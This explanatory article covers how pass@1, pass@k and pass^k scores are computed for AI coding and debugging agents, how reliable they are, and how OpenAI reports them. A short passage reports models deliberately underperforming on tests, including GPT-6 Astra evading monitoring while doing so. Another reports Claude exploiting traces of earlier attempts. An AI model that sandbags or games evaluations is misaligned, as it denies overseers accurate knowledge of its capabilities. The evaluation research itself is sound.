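# How reliable single-attempt scores are for AI coding and debugging agents

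## What a single-attempt score is and how it is calculated

An AI coding agent is a language model with a program that lets it read files, run commands and change code over many steps. Developers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and most often quote the share of tasks an agent gets right in one attempt, usually called pass@1. AI companies publish pass@1 when they release a model, and researchers use it to show that a new method beats an old one. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, note that a reported gain of 3% may be enough for a company to adopt a new model. Whether a gain of that size justifies that decision depends on how the score is calculated.

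### The parts of an evaluation

A task is one problem with fixed inputs and a condition for success. The agent that works on it has two parts, a language model and a harness. The model only produces text. The harness, which some papers call a "scaffold", is the program around the model. It turns some of that text into actions such as opening a file or running a test, returns the results to the model, and sets limits and instructions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, points out that an agent's score measures the model and harness together. Changing the harness can change the score a lot. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one harness and 34.9% in another on the same tasks. Limits on memory and running time also matter, and Anthropic argues elsewhere that agents with different limits are in effect taking different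 tests.

An attempt is one try by an agent at one task, from the prompt to the finished product. It may contain hundreds of steps. If an agent writes four fixes, sees each one fail the agent's own checks and hands in a fifth, it has made one attempt. A run is one attempt at every task in the benchmark. The grader decides whether an attempt passed, and can be a set of software tests, a person or another language model.

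### One bug from prompt to verdict

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set the pattern for bug-fixing tasks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They built 2,294 tasks from those that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. OpenAI later had software engineers screen 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Ninety-three developers took part, with three assigned to each task, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a description by the independent evaluator Epoch AI.

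One of the 500 comes from Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the issue and the human fix. Django checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which let through usernames that ended in a line break, because `$` in Python matches both at the end of a text and just before a line break that ends it. The human fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in two validators, one for ASCII names and one for Unicode names.

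To turn this into a test, the evaluator restores Django's code to its state before the fix and gives the agent that code and the text of the issue. The agent sees neither the human fix nor the tests used to grade its work. It searches for the validators, perhaps reproduces the fault, and edits the file. The evaluator then applies the agent's edits to the old code and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on a correct fix. Here, at least one must check for the stray line break. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the edits, which guards against a fix for usernames that breaks something else, such as logins. The median task in the original SWE-bench has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

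Under the official protocol, which *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) restates, a single failed test fails the attempt. An agent that repaired only the ASCII validator would score zero, provided that some test covers the other validator. The protocol doesn't compare the agent's code with the human fix, so an agent could leave the pattern alone, add a separate check for line breaks, and still succeed if the tests pass.

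This kind of grading almost always gives the same result for the same edits, though a test occasionally fails for an unrelated reason, such as a different version of Python. The randomness comes mainly from what the agent does before grading. A language model chooses each piece of text at random, with some options more likely than others, and a different choice early on can lead to a different search and a different fix.

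### When the product is an explanation

Suppose the task were to explain why those usernames got through. The agent might do the same work, but a grader could not check its answer by running it. The makers of the task have to write a reference answer, here the behaviour of `$`, and the grader has to decide whether the agent's answer means the same thing. "The pattern does not anchor to the true end of the string" probably does. "The validation is too permissive" only restates the symptom, and "The sign-up form fails to strip whitespace" is plausible but names a different fault. The grader also has to decide whether to accept an answer that lists three possible causes when only one is right.

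A rubric, a written list of criteria applied by a person or a language model (an LLM judge), can settle some of these cases in advance. Anthropic considers model-based graders flexible enough for free-form text, but they can give different verdicts on the same answer and need to be checked against human experts. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This is easy to meet for the line break and harder for a complicated failure such as those in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 diagnosis problems from OpenAI's own research. Explanations can also be partly right, and because pass@1 counts each answer as either right or wrong, somebody has to decide how much of the cause an explanation must identify to pass.

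From here on, the arithmetic is the same for both kinds of task. It does not check the verdicts, so any wrong verdict is counted in the score.

### A probability and its estimate

An agent has some probability of success on each task, and pass@1 is the average of those probabilities over the tasks. Nobody can observe pass@1 directly. A single run shows only whether the agent succeeded or failed on each task, and the share of successes is an estimate of pass@1.

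*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three problems that its model, Codex, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. If those three made up a whole benchmark, pass@1 would be 35.8%, which is the average score over many runs. A single run could not score 35.8%, because it can only solve none, one, two or all three of the problems. It would score 33% about three times in four, 67% about one time in six, and zero about one time in twelve. The score from one run is therefore an unbiased estimate of pass@1, meaning it is right on average, but any particular run can be far off.

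Some basic terms make "far off" precise. A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages: a rise from 31% to 33% is two percentage points, although it is a relative gain of about 6%. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimated score and the value it estimates. For one run over N tasks, with success probability p on each, it is

standard error = √(sum of p(1 − p) over the tasks) / N.

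A task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to that sum, and a task it solves half the time adds the most. The three-problem benchmark has a standard error of 16 percentage points. A benchmark with 500 tasks in the same mixture would have a standard error of 1.3 points.

That figure applies only to these 500 tasks. Estimating how the agent does on bugs of this sort in general requires treating the tasks as a sample, which adds uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The standard error of a single run is then √(P(1 − P)/N), where P is pass@1, and in the example it rises to 2.1 points. A published margin of error means little unless readers know whether it applies only to the benchmark's tasks or to similar bugs in general.

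A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If people repeated the measurement many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In the example, the interval around 35.8% would run from about 32% to 40%.

Running more attempts per task reduces the error that comes from the agent's own variation. With m attempts at a task and c successes, the estimate for that task is c/m, and the average over tasks estimates pass@1. Bjarnason and colleagues show that this average equals the mean score of m separate runs. Ten runs of the three-problem benchmark would cut its standard error from 16 points to 5. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, single runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so repeated runs are needed in practice.

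### Pass@k and pass^k

Repeated attempts also make it possible to estimate two other quantities. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, averaged in the same way. For a task with c successes in m attempts, the estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The reasoning is a matter of counting. There are C(m, k) ways to pick k of the recorded attempts, and C(m − c, k) of those picks contain only failures. The rest contain at least one success. Likewise C(c, k) picks contain nothing but successes.

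If an agent succeeds in three of ten attempts at a task, there are 45 possible pairs of attempts. Both attempts failed in 21 of these pairs, so at least one succeeded in the other 24, and pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. Both succeeded in only 3 pairs, so pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. At k = 1, both formulas give 3/10, or 30%.

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 53% | 7% |
| 3 | 71% | 0.8% |
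| 5 | 92% | 0% |

Treating the observed 30% as the true rate, instead of counting, makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high on average, because it lets the same attempt be drawn more than once. It would give 1 − 0.7² = 51% for pass@2 and 0.3² = 9% for pass^2. Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut for pass@k.

Two agents with the same pass@1 on a benchmark can have different pass@k and pass^k scores. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never the rest scores 50% on pass@1, pass@2 (at least one of two attempts succeeds) and pass^2 (both succeed). An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@2 is 75% and its pass^2 is 25%. A single run cannot distinguish these agents, because calculating pass@2 or pass^2 requires at least two attempts per task.

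All of this assumes that attempts do not affect one another. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading traces of earlier attempts in the project's version history. A memory shortage that makes several attempts fail at once also violates the assumption.

### How the metric reached agents

Measuring success within a set number of attempts predates coding agents. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) tested a system that translated line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs averaging about 15 lines. It measured "success rate at B", the fraction of programs the system got right within B trials. Allowing 100 trials raised that rate from about a quarter to 44.7%. Chen and colleagues credit *SPoC* with the pass@k metric, which they developed into its present form. Their benchmark, HumanEval, consists of 164 short Python problems with an average of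 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem, and 70.2% when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 samples passed its tests.

Drawing exactly k samples and checking whether any worked gave noisy results, so Chen and colleagues drew 200 per problem and used the counting formula. Even pass@1 therefore began as an average over many tries. *PythonSaga* (2024), a later benchmark paper, notes that most code models reported pass@1 but from very different numbers of samples. The StarCoder team used 200 for open models and 20 for models it accessed through a paid API.

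An agent needs far more computation per attempt than a model answering a HumanEval problem, where the answer is a few lines long. The 60,000 agent attempts in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens (pieces of text), or about 426,000 per attempt. They say most researchers now run an agent once per task, call the result pass@1, and too rarely report the number of runs.

### What reports mean by pass@1

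Others average several runs and still call the result a single-attempt score. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026), Google labels its scores pass@1 unless it notes otherwise, yet its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, is the mean of five runs. Google explains that "single attempt" rules out majority voting and parallel computation. The term therefore restricts how the agent produces each answer, and Google can still repeat the measurement and average the results.

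OpenAI has used several scoring conventions at once. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, reports "pass@1 over 3 rollouts" for CVE-Bench, where the agent must find and exploit flaws in web applications. For capture-the-flag exercises, which are security puzzles with a hidden string to recover, OpenAI made 16 attempts and reported pass@12. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, it counted a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) kept all three conventions. By the time of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), CVE-Bench and the capture-the-flag set had become too easy for the models, and OpenAI reported both pass@1 and pass@4 for SRE-Bench, a newer test of reverse engineering.

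The choice greatly affects the score. The last column below gives the expected score of a hypothetical agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at every task.

| Report and benchmark | Attempts per task | Figure reported | Expected score at 10% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, SWE-Bench Pro | 5 | average, labelled pass@1 | 10% |
| OpenAI, CVE-Bench | 3 | pass@1 | 10% |
| OpenAI, SRE-Bench | 4 | pass@4, beside pass@1 | 34% |
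| OpenAI, capture-the-flag | 16 | pass@12 | 72% |
| OpenAI, cyber range | 16 | any success | 81% |

The 72% figure depends on using the counting formula. OpenAI describes its pass@12 as taken "over the best set of rollouts". If that means the best 12 of the 16, one success among the 16 would be enough, and the figure would again be 81%.

Reported figures sometimes indicate that a pass@1 score is an average over several attempts per problem, even when the label doesn't say so. The GPT-5.5 card lists a pass@1 of 5.8% for one model on the 20 problems of OpenAI-Proof Q&A, but one pass-or-fail attempt per problem could only yield multiples of 5%. The card also reports results from the UK government's AI Security Institute on expert-level security tasks, where GPT-5.5 had a pass@5 of 90.5% ± 12.9% and its predecessor had 71.4% ± 19.8%. Those percentages fit 19 and 15 tasks out of 21, and the margins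 match 1.96 standard errors for 21 tasks (dividing by N − 1, as is usual for small samples), so they are very likely 95% confidence intervals. GPT-5.5's pass@1 was 66.7% ± 15.9%. One attempt at each of 21 tasks would have given a margin of nearly 21 points, which suggests that this pass@1 is also an average over several attempts.

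## Tests in which an agent must explain a bug

The 5.8% score discussed above comes from OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test in which the agent submits only an explanation. OpenAI has used this test, and later a larger set of debugging tasks, to help judge how close its models are to doing an AI researcher's work.

### Twenty problems from OpenAI's own work

OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests agents on 20 research and engineering bottlenecks that OpenAI's staff ran into. The name refers to their difficulty, as each took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. Each also delayed a major project by at least a day, and some influenced the outcome of large training runs and launches. OpenAI's examples include unexpected drops in performance, odd training metrics, and subtle implementation bugs. The agent works in a container, an isolated computing environment that holds the code and the files left by the original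 runs, such as logs and experiment data. It must use these to identify and explain the root cause.

OpenAI gives no sample problem, so this example is invented. A language model in training scores worse than last month's model did at the same stage, although nobody meant to change anything important. The agent compares the two versions of the code, reads the logs, and finds that a new data-loading routine feeds the same documents to several machines. A good answer names that routine and explains what it does wrong. An answer that said only "The training data is less varied than before" would be true, but the team would still have to do most of the search.

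OpenAI's descriptions of December 2025, March 2026 and April 2026 contain the same single sentence on scoring: "Each solution is graded pass@1." OpenAI doesn't identify the grader, which could be a researcher who worked on the original problem or a language model with a reference answer. It also doesn't give the number of attempts per problem or a rule for how much of the cause an explanation must cover. For other tests in the December card, OpenAI explains that hidden unit tests grade the agent's code changes and that detailed rubrics grade its attempts to replicate research papers. These details matter more for written explanations than for code, because the verdict on an explanation depends heavily on the grader.

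### Scores that are not multiples of 5%

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) lists an older model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as the highest scorer, at 8.33%. The GPT-5.5 card, published in April, lists GPT-5.3-Codex as the highest of three models, at 5.8%, so GPT-5.5 scored no higher than that.

Neither score can come from one pass-or-fail attempt at each of the 20 problems. Three attempts per problem could produce the March score of 8.33%, as five successes in 60, but the April score of 5.8% requires at least six. Six attempts per problem would fit both scores, with ten successes in 120 for March and seven for April.

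OpenAI appears to have averaged over several attempts, judging from the arithmetic, but other explanations are possible. It could have made fewer attempts and graded each answer several times, or it could have run only 12 of the problems for the March card, in which case one success would be 8.33%. Partial credit could explain almost any figure, but it doesn't fit the label pass@1. Averaging is the most natural reading, partly because OpenAI does the same for CVE-Bench.

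The number of successes is very small on any of these readings. A grader that wrongly accepted one answer in 20 could produce scores like these even if no answer were correct.

### How much 20 problems can establish

The usual margin of 1.96 standard errors is unreliable for scores this low. If an agent solves none of the 20 problems, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any chance that the agent could solve such a problem. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this by including the true success rates that could plausibly have produced the result.

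An agent with success rate p fails all 20 problems with probability (1 − p)^20. That probability is 36% for a success rate of 5% and 12% for a rate of 10%. It falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval, at a rate of 16.8%, so a score of zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. The other rows here are calculated the same way, for one attempt at each problem.

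| Problems solved | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 9% to 49% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% |

Intervals this wide make rankings unreliable. Suppose one agent can solve 5% of problems like these and another can solve 10%. If each attempts 20 problems once, the weaker agent will match or beat the stronger one about 39% of the time.

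These intervals are based on the assumption that the 20 problems are a random sample of their kind. OpenAI picked them because they were unusually costly, so the results are weak evidence of how well agents would explain OpenAI's ordinary bugs, which are presumably easier.

Making six attempts at each of 20 problems narrows the interval less than attempting 120 different problems would. A score of 5.8% would correspond to seven successes in 120 attempts, and if all the attempts were independent, the interval would run from about 2% to 12%. But the agent might have solved one problem in all six attempts and another only once. Its score would then depend almost entirely on whether the first problem happened to be in the set, and the standard error calculated from the 20 per-problem averages would be 5.0 percentage points. If the seven successes came from seven different problems, the standard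 error would be only 1.8 points. The published score would be the same in both cases, so readers can't calculate its margin of error without the results for each problem.

### Whether newer models got worse

The published scores seem to fall with newer models. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 8.33%, its successor GPT-5.3-Codex scored 5.8%, and GPT-5.5 did no better than that. If OpenAI made six attempts per problem in both cases, the drop between the two Codex models is three fewer successes in 120 attempts. Their scores also come from different cards, and OpenAI cautions that the scores it lists for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

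A larger gap would not prove much either. Suppose GPT-5.5 had succeeded in one of 60 attempts (1.7%), more than two-thirds below GPT-5.3-Codex's rate of seven in 120 (5.8%). If those eight successes had been distributed at random among the 180 attempts, GPT-5.5 would have had one or none of them about 19% of the time. This calculation treats every attempt as independent. If the successes cluster on one or two problems, the evidence for a general decline is even weaker.

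Results for each problem could show whether one model is worse than another at that problem. If GPT-5.3-Codex solved a problem in all six of its attempts and GPT-5.5 failed it in all three of its own, that would be good evidence that GPT-5.5 was worse at that problem, though not at others. If the three failures were distributed at random among the nine attempts, all three would fall to GPT-5.5 only once in 84 times.

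GPT-5.5 did better on the other tests in the April card. It scored slightly higher than the comparison models on Monorepo-Bench, where agents reproduce code changes from a large internal codebase, and it beat GPT-5.4 Thinking on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The decline in diagnosis may be real, but a difference of a few successes on 20 very hard problems is weak evidence for it.

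### Forty-one research bugs

The April card also includes a larger test, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. It uses 41 real bugs from research experiments at OpenAI, which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI considers debugging a possible early sign of growing research ability, because many of these tasks require searching through large amounts of information but no new infrastructure. Six tasks concern alignment auditing. Without being told what to look for, the agent must rediscover model misbehaviour or a faulty training environment that OpenAI found in real experiments.

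GPT-5.5 had the highest score, a median of 50.5%, but OpenAI judged that this was not a significant improvement over GPT-5.4 Thinking. With 41 bugs and a score near 50%, the standard error of a single pass-or-fail run is about 8 points, including uncertainty from the choice of bugs. Two such scores would have to differ by about 22 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparing the agents bug by bug can reduce the difference needed, because both face the same tasks.

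It isn't clear what the 50.5% is a median of. It can't be the share of the 41 bugs solved in one run, since 20 bugs would be 48.8% and 21 would be 51.2%. The median of several runs would have to be one of these shares or, for an even number of runs, the midpoint between two of them, and 50.5% is neither. Partial credit would explain the figure, as would averaging several attempts at each bug before taking the median.

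OpenAI used a different rule when it analysed how the results vary with task length. It made "very rough estimates" of how long each bug would have taken an experienced researcher, and counted an attempt as a pass if the agent gave any help that would unblock the user, including a partial explanation of the cause or the fix. In the invented example, an agent that pointed to the data-loading routine without saying what was wrong with it would probably pass. Even so, the models' success rate fell on the longest tasks.

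OpenAI specified a pass-or-fail threshold for this analysis, which suggests that the main score gives partial credit, though OpenAI doesn't say so. The looser rule is a reasonable way to measure how useful an agent is to a person who will finish the job. A researcher who has been stuck for a day may gain a lot from learning which file to look in, even if the agent misidentifies the exact fault. But a score under this rule will tend to be higher than the share of bugs an agent can diagnose alone.

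For the same reason, the gap between GPT-5.5's 50.5% here and its score of at most 5.8% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A is hard to interpret, though it is too large to be due to chance. The Q&A problems were harder, since each took a whole team more than a day. Stricter grading and defects that OpenAI later found in the Q&A test may each account for some of the rest.

### Using low scores to rule out a capability

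OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level in the AI self-improvement category if it is equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer". After testing GPT-5.4 Thinking on a set of evaluations that then included Monorepo-Bench, MLE-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, OpenAI concluded that "we can rule this out". The GPT-5.5 card repeats the paragraph with this conclusion but still names the older model, so as written it rules out High only for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

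The argument is that a mid-career research engineer would do well on these tests and the model did not, so the model is not equivalent to one. Sampling error barely weakens this argument. Even with two successes in 20, the upper end of the model's confidence interval would be 32%, which is still clearly too low if a competent engineer could explain most of the problems.

OpenAI reports no human score for OpenAI-Proof Q&A, so a score of 5.8% shows that the problems are hard for the model but doesn't support the assumption that an engineer would do better. The problems took more than a day for teams who could consult colleagues and, presumably, often run new experiments. One engineer with only the code and the old logs might also fail most of them. OpenAI handled this better in biology by testing people too. For TroubleshootingBench, a test about errors in laboratory procedures, 12 experts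 with PhDs answered the questions, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold.

The argument also requires that the model was trying. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on a question-answering test fell by six percentage points when it had an incentive to underperform, but found no such drop for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. These findings don't show that any model deliberately underperformed on the debugging tests, but they do mean that low scores need more support as evidence of inability than high scores need as evidence of ability.

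### Why OpenAI dropped one test and kept the other

OpenAI removed OpenAI-Proof Q&A from its self-improvement tests in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that a review had found some problems "not solvable under test conditions", which made the overall results harder to interpret. OpenAI doesn't describe the defects or say how many problems had them, but a problem could be unsolvable if, for instance, a log file needed to explain the bug was missing from the container.

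The agent's success rate on solvable problems depends on how many of the 20 problems were impossible. If the 5.8% came from seven successes in 120 attempts and five problems were impossible, the agent succeeded in seven of 90 attempts at solvable problems, or 7.8%. If ten were impossible, the rate was 11.7%. Both rates are still low, so the defect alone doesn't overturn the earlier conclusion, but some of the failures OpenAI counted towards that conclusion were caused by the defect in the test.

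The other tests behind the March conclusion were also becoming less useful. OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench in July because models were approaching its maximum score, and it revised MLE-Bench to replace tasks that were too easy or uninformative. It kept the debugging evaluation and added tests of writing fast code for its own hardware, improving a small training run, and designing further training for an existing model. It also began plotting scores against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on each problem, instead of giving one score per model.

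OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three new models, was "meaningfully" better than GPT-5.5 at debugging but still solved only some of the harder tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a 16-point lead over GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's self-improvement tests, but that figure combines debugging with several other skills. None of the three models reached OpenAI's High level for self-improvement capability. OpenAI also cited the independent evaluator METR, which judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

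GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test in September. This equals 32 of 41 bugs, which suggests that OpenAI was now marking each bug as either solved or unsolved. If so, the score is not strictly comparable with GPT-5.5's 50.5%, and the change in scoring could account for part of the 27.5-point difference. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, which is about 2.7 standard errors even when calculated as if the two agents had faced separate sets of bugs.

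For this test OpenAI mentioned an "indicative threshold" for High and placed Astra below it, without saying what the threshold was. Astra's score of 32 out of 41 (78.05%) has an exact 95% interval from 62% to 89%. Unless the threshold was above 89%, the test could not rule out that Astra's general success rate on such bugs was already past it. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a model near the threshold could end up on the other side if the grader judged one or two bugs differently. If 78.05% was the best score from several reasoning-effort settings, it probably overstates Astra's ability slightly, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck.

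In November 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement, the first model it had released externally to do so, and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations it used to assess High from "additional informational assessments". OpenAI had removed OpenAI-Proof Q&A from the self-improvement tests four months earlier, so it probably played no part in the decision. The debugging evaluation may have, since in September it was still one of the tests and had its own threshold for High. If OpenAI kept both the test and the threshold, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had to solve at least 33 of the 41 bugs to reach it.

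## The case for one attempt per task

OpenAI probably averaged several attempts at each of its 20 problems, but on larger benchmarks many evaluators run the agent once per task and publish the result. They are choosing both to report pass@1 and to estimate it from a single run. A good reason to report pass@1 isn't necessarily a reason to run the agent only once, since the average of ten runs also estimates pass@1.

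### What a user sees

A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug usually gets one fix. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, argue that users want a task solved without having to ask again, which makes single-attempt success "a central measure of practical performance". A retry may solve a task that failed the first time, but on long tasks each retry takes more time and computation. For coding, Anthropic is likewise often most interested in whether the agent finds a solution on the first try.

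A user who asks for several attempts also has to recognise one that worked. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its pass@5 is 67%, but the benchmark identifies successful attempts with hidden tests that the user doesn't have. A user who picked one of the five fixes at random would be right 20% of the time, the same as pass@1. Running the project's existing tests would eliminate some of the bad fixes. Explanations are harder to check, and a researcher who receives five different accounts of why a training run went wrong still has to do much of the diagnosis.

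These are reasons to care about pass@1, but they don't show that one attempt per task is enough to measure it. Anthropic favours several attempts per task, as do Milletarì and Kundu. The case for a single attempt depends on cost and statistics.

### Expensive attempts and large gaps

Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for the two models they ran on their own machines, or roughly 44 per run through 500 tasks. Repeats can also force evaluators to leave tasks out. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, tested whether agents still fix bugs after harmless rewrites of the surrounding code. They made 40 attempts per task, half on the original code and half on rewritten versions, and their budget limited them to 54 of the 1,231 tasks in two benchmarks. Each agent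 needed 2,160 attempts, enough to try all 1,231 tasks once with more than 900 left over, though that would not have answered their question about rewrites.

A single run is often enough when the difference between two agents is large. Devstral-2 scored between 61.8% and 65.0% in ten runs with its better harness, and never above 37.0% in ten runs with the other, so one run of each combination would have shown a gap of at least 24.8 percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical run-to-run variation, one run per agent is enough to detect a 10-point difference on the same 500 tasks at least 80% of the time. Anthropic similarly advises teams starting to build an agent that 20 to 50 tasks are enough at first, because early changes tend to have large effects.

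### Why a new task is worth more than a repeat

The statistical argument starts by treating a benchmark's tasks as random draws from a much larger population of possible tasks, as Miller (2024) does in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The aim is then to estimate the agent's average success over that population, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls a "question universe".

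Two kinds of luck affect the estimate. The benchmark may happen to contain easy tasks, and the agent may happen to do well on the tasks it gets. If the agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, then B, for "between tasks", is the variance of these probabilities across the population of tasks (their average squared distance from their mean). The result of a single attempt at task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and W, for "within tasks", is the average of that variance over the population.

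If the agent makes K independent attempts at a task, the average of their results varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. A randomly chosen task's average score therefore has a total variance of B + W/K. Taking the mean over N independently chosen tasks divides this by N:

variance of the mean = B/N + W/(N·K)

The standard error is the square root of the result. More attempts per task reduce only the within-task term, W/(N·K), while more tasks reduce both terms.

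If the total number of attempts is fixed at R = N·K, the variance becomes (K·B + W)/R, which increases with K whenever tasks differ in difficulty. The best value of K is therefore 1, with every attempt on a new task. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves this in general, except that repeats can help when each new task carries its own cost. Making only one attempt per task does not bias the score.

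One attempt per task also makes the margin of error easy to calculate. When K is 1, B + W equals P(1 − P), where P is pass@1, so the usual formula √(P(1 − P)/N) covers both kinds of luck. With repeated attempts, the margin is easier to get wrong. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and found a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 different tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

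The benefit of repeated attempts depends on the relative sizes of B and W. In one of Miller's examples, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. A second attempt at every question then cuts the variance by a third, whereas doubling the number of questions cuts it by half. Even unlimited attempts at the same questions could cut it by only two-thirds.

Repeated attempts may add less precision for real agents, because many tasks are either far too hard for them or reliably easy. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. Differences between attempts at the same task made up 34% of the total variance of a single attempt. Unlimited repeats would therefore have reduced the standard error by only about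 a fifth compared with one attempt per task.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports similar evidence from simulations using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design that added new questions first. That design also varied prompt wording once it ran out of questions, so new questions may not account for all of the improvement.

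### The formula applied to a coding agent

Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for coding agents, ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using the R2E-Gym harness. Its pass@1 was 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

For a single run, P(1 − P) is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.2257, so the total standard error is √(0.2257/500), or 2.1 points. The ten runs all used the same tasks, so the 1.5-point variation comes only from within tasks. W/500 is therefore 0.015², which makes W about 0.1125. Subtracting this from 0.2257 leaves about 0.1132 for B, so the two sources of luck are almost equal for this agent.

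With ten runs on each of 500 tasks, the variance is 0.1132/500 + 0.1125/5,000, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. One run on each of 1,000 comparable tasks would have a variance of 0.2257/1,000 and a standard error of 1.5 points. The table also includes two other designs.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
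| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.6 points |
| 500 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

A thousand attempts at different tasks would thus be slightly more precise than 5,000 attempts at the same 500 tasks, and about as precise as an unlimited number of attempts at those 500. The advantage of adding tasks over repeating them is larger still for Devstral-2 in its better harness, where pass@1 was 63.5% and the run-to-run standard deviation was 1.1 points. Only about a quarter of the score's variance comes from differences between attempts at the same task, so ten runs would reduce the standard error only from 2.2 points to 1.9.

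These figures are approximate because ten runs give only a rough estimate of run-to-run variation. The formula also assumes every verdict is correct; grading errors would add another term.

### Who defends the practice and who follows it

Researchers use a single attempt per task much more often than they explicitly defend it. Mahmud and colleagues defend it clearly in an appendix that explains "why K=1 is the efficient allocation". Their argument concerns rewritten versions of a task, not different tasks. For each task, they used a program to generate 20 versions of the code and had the agent attempt each version once. Generating a new version took few resources compared with an agent attempt. The original code had only one version, and the agent attempted it 20 times. Their study therefore supports single attempts where new material is easy to produce and repeated attempts where it isn't.

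Leaderboards generally present the score without this reasoning. SWE-bench gives one main figure for each entry, the percentage of tasks solved. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the model-testing company Vals AI labels all its results as pass@1. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, criticises single-run reporting and describes it as common practice.

Google comes closer to giving a reason for single attempts. It averages several runs on its smaller benchmarks "to reduce variance", which implies that larger ones need this less. This fits the formula, whose terms both shrink as the number of tasks grows. But running one attempt per task is far from universal. Epoch AI says scores on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard are generally averages over several repetitions.

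### When tasks are few or related

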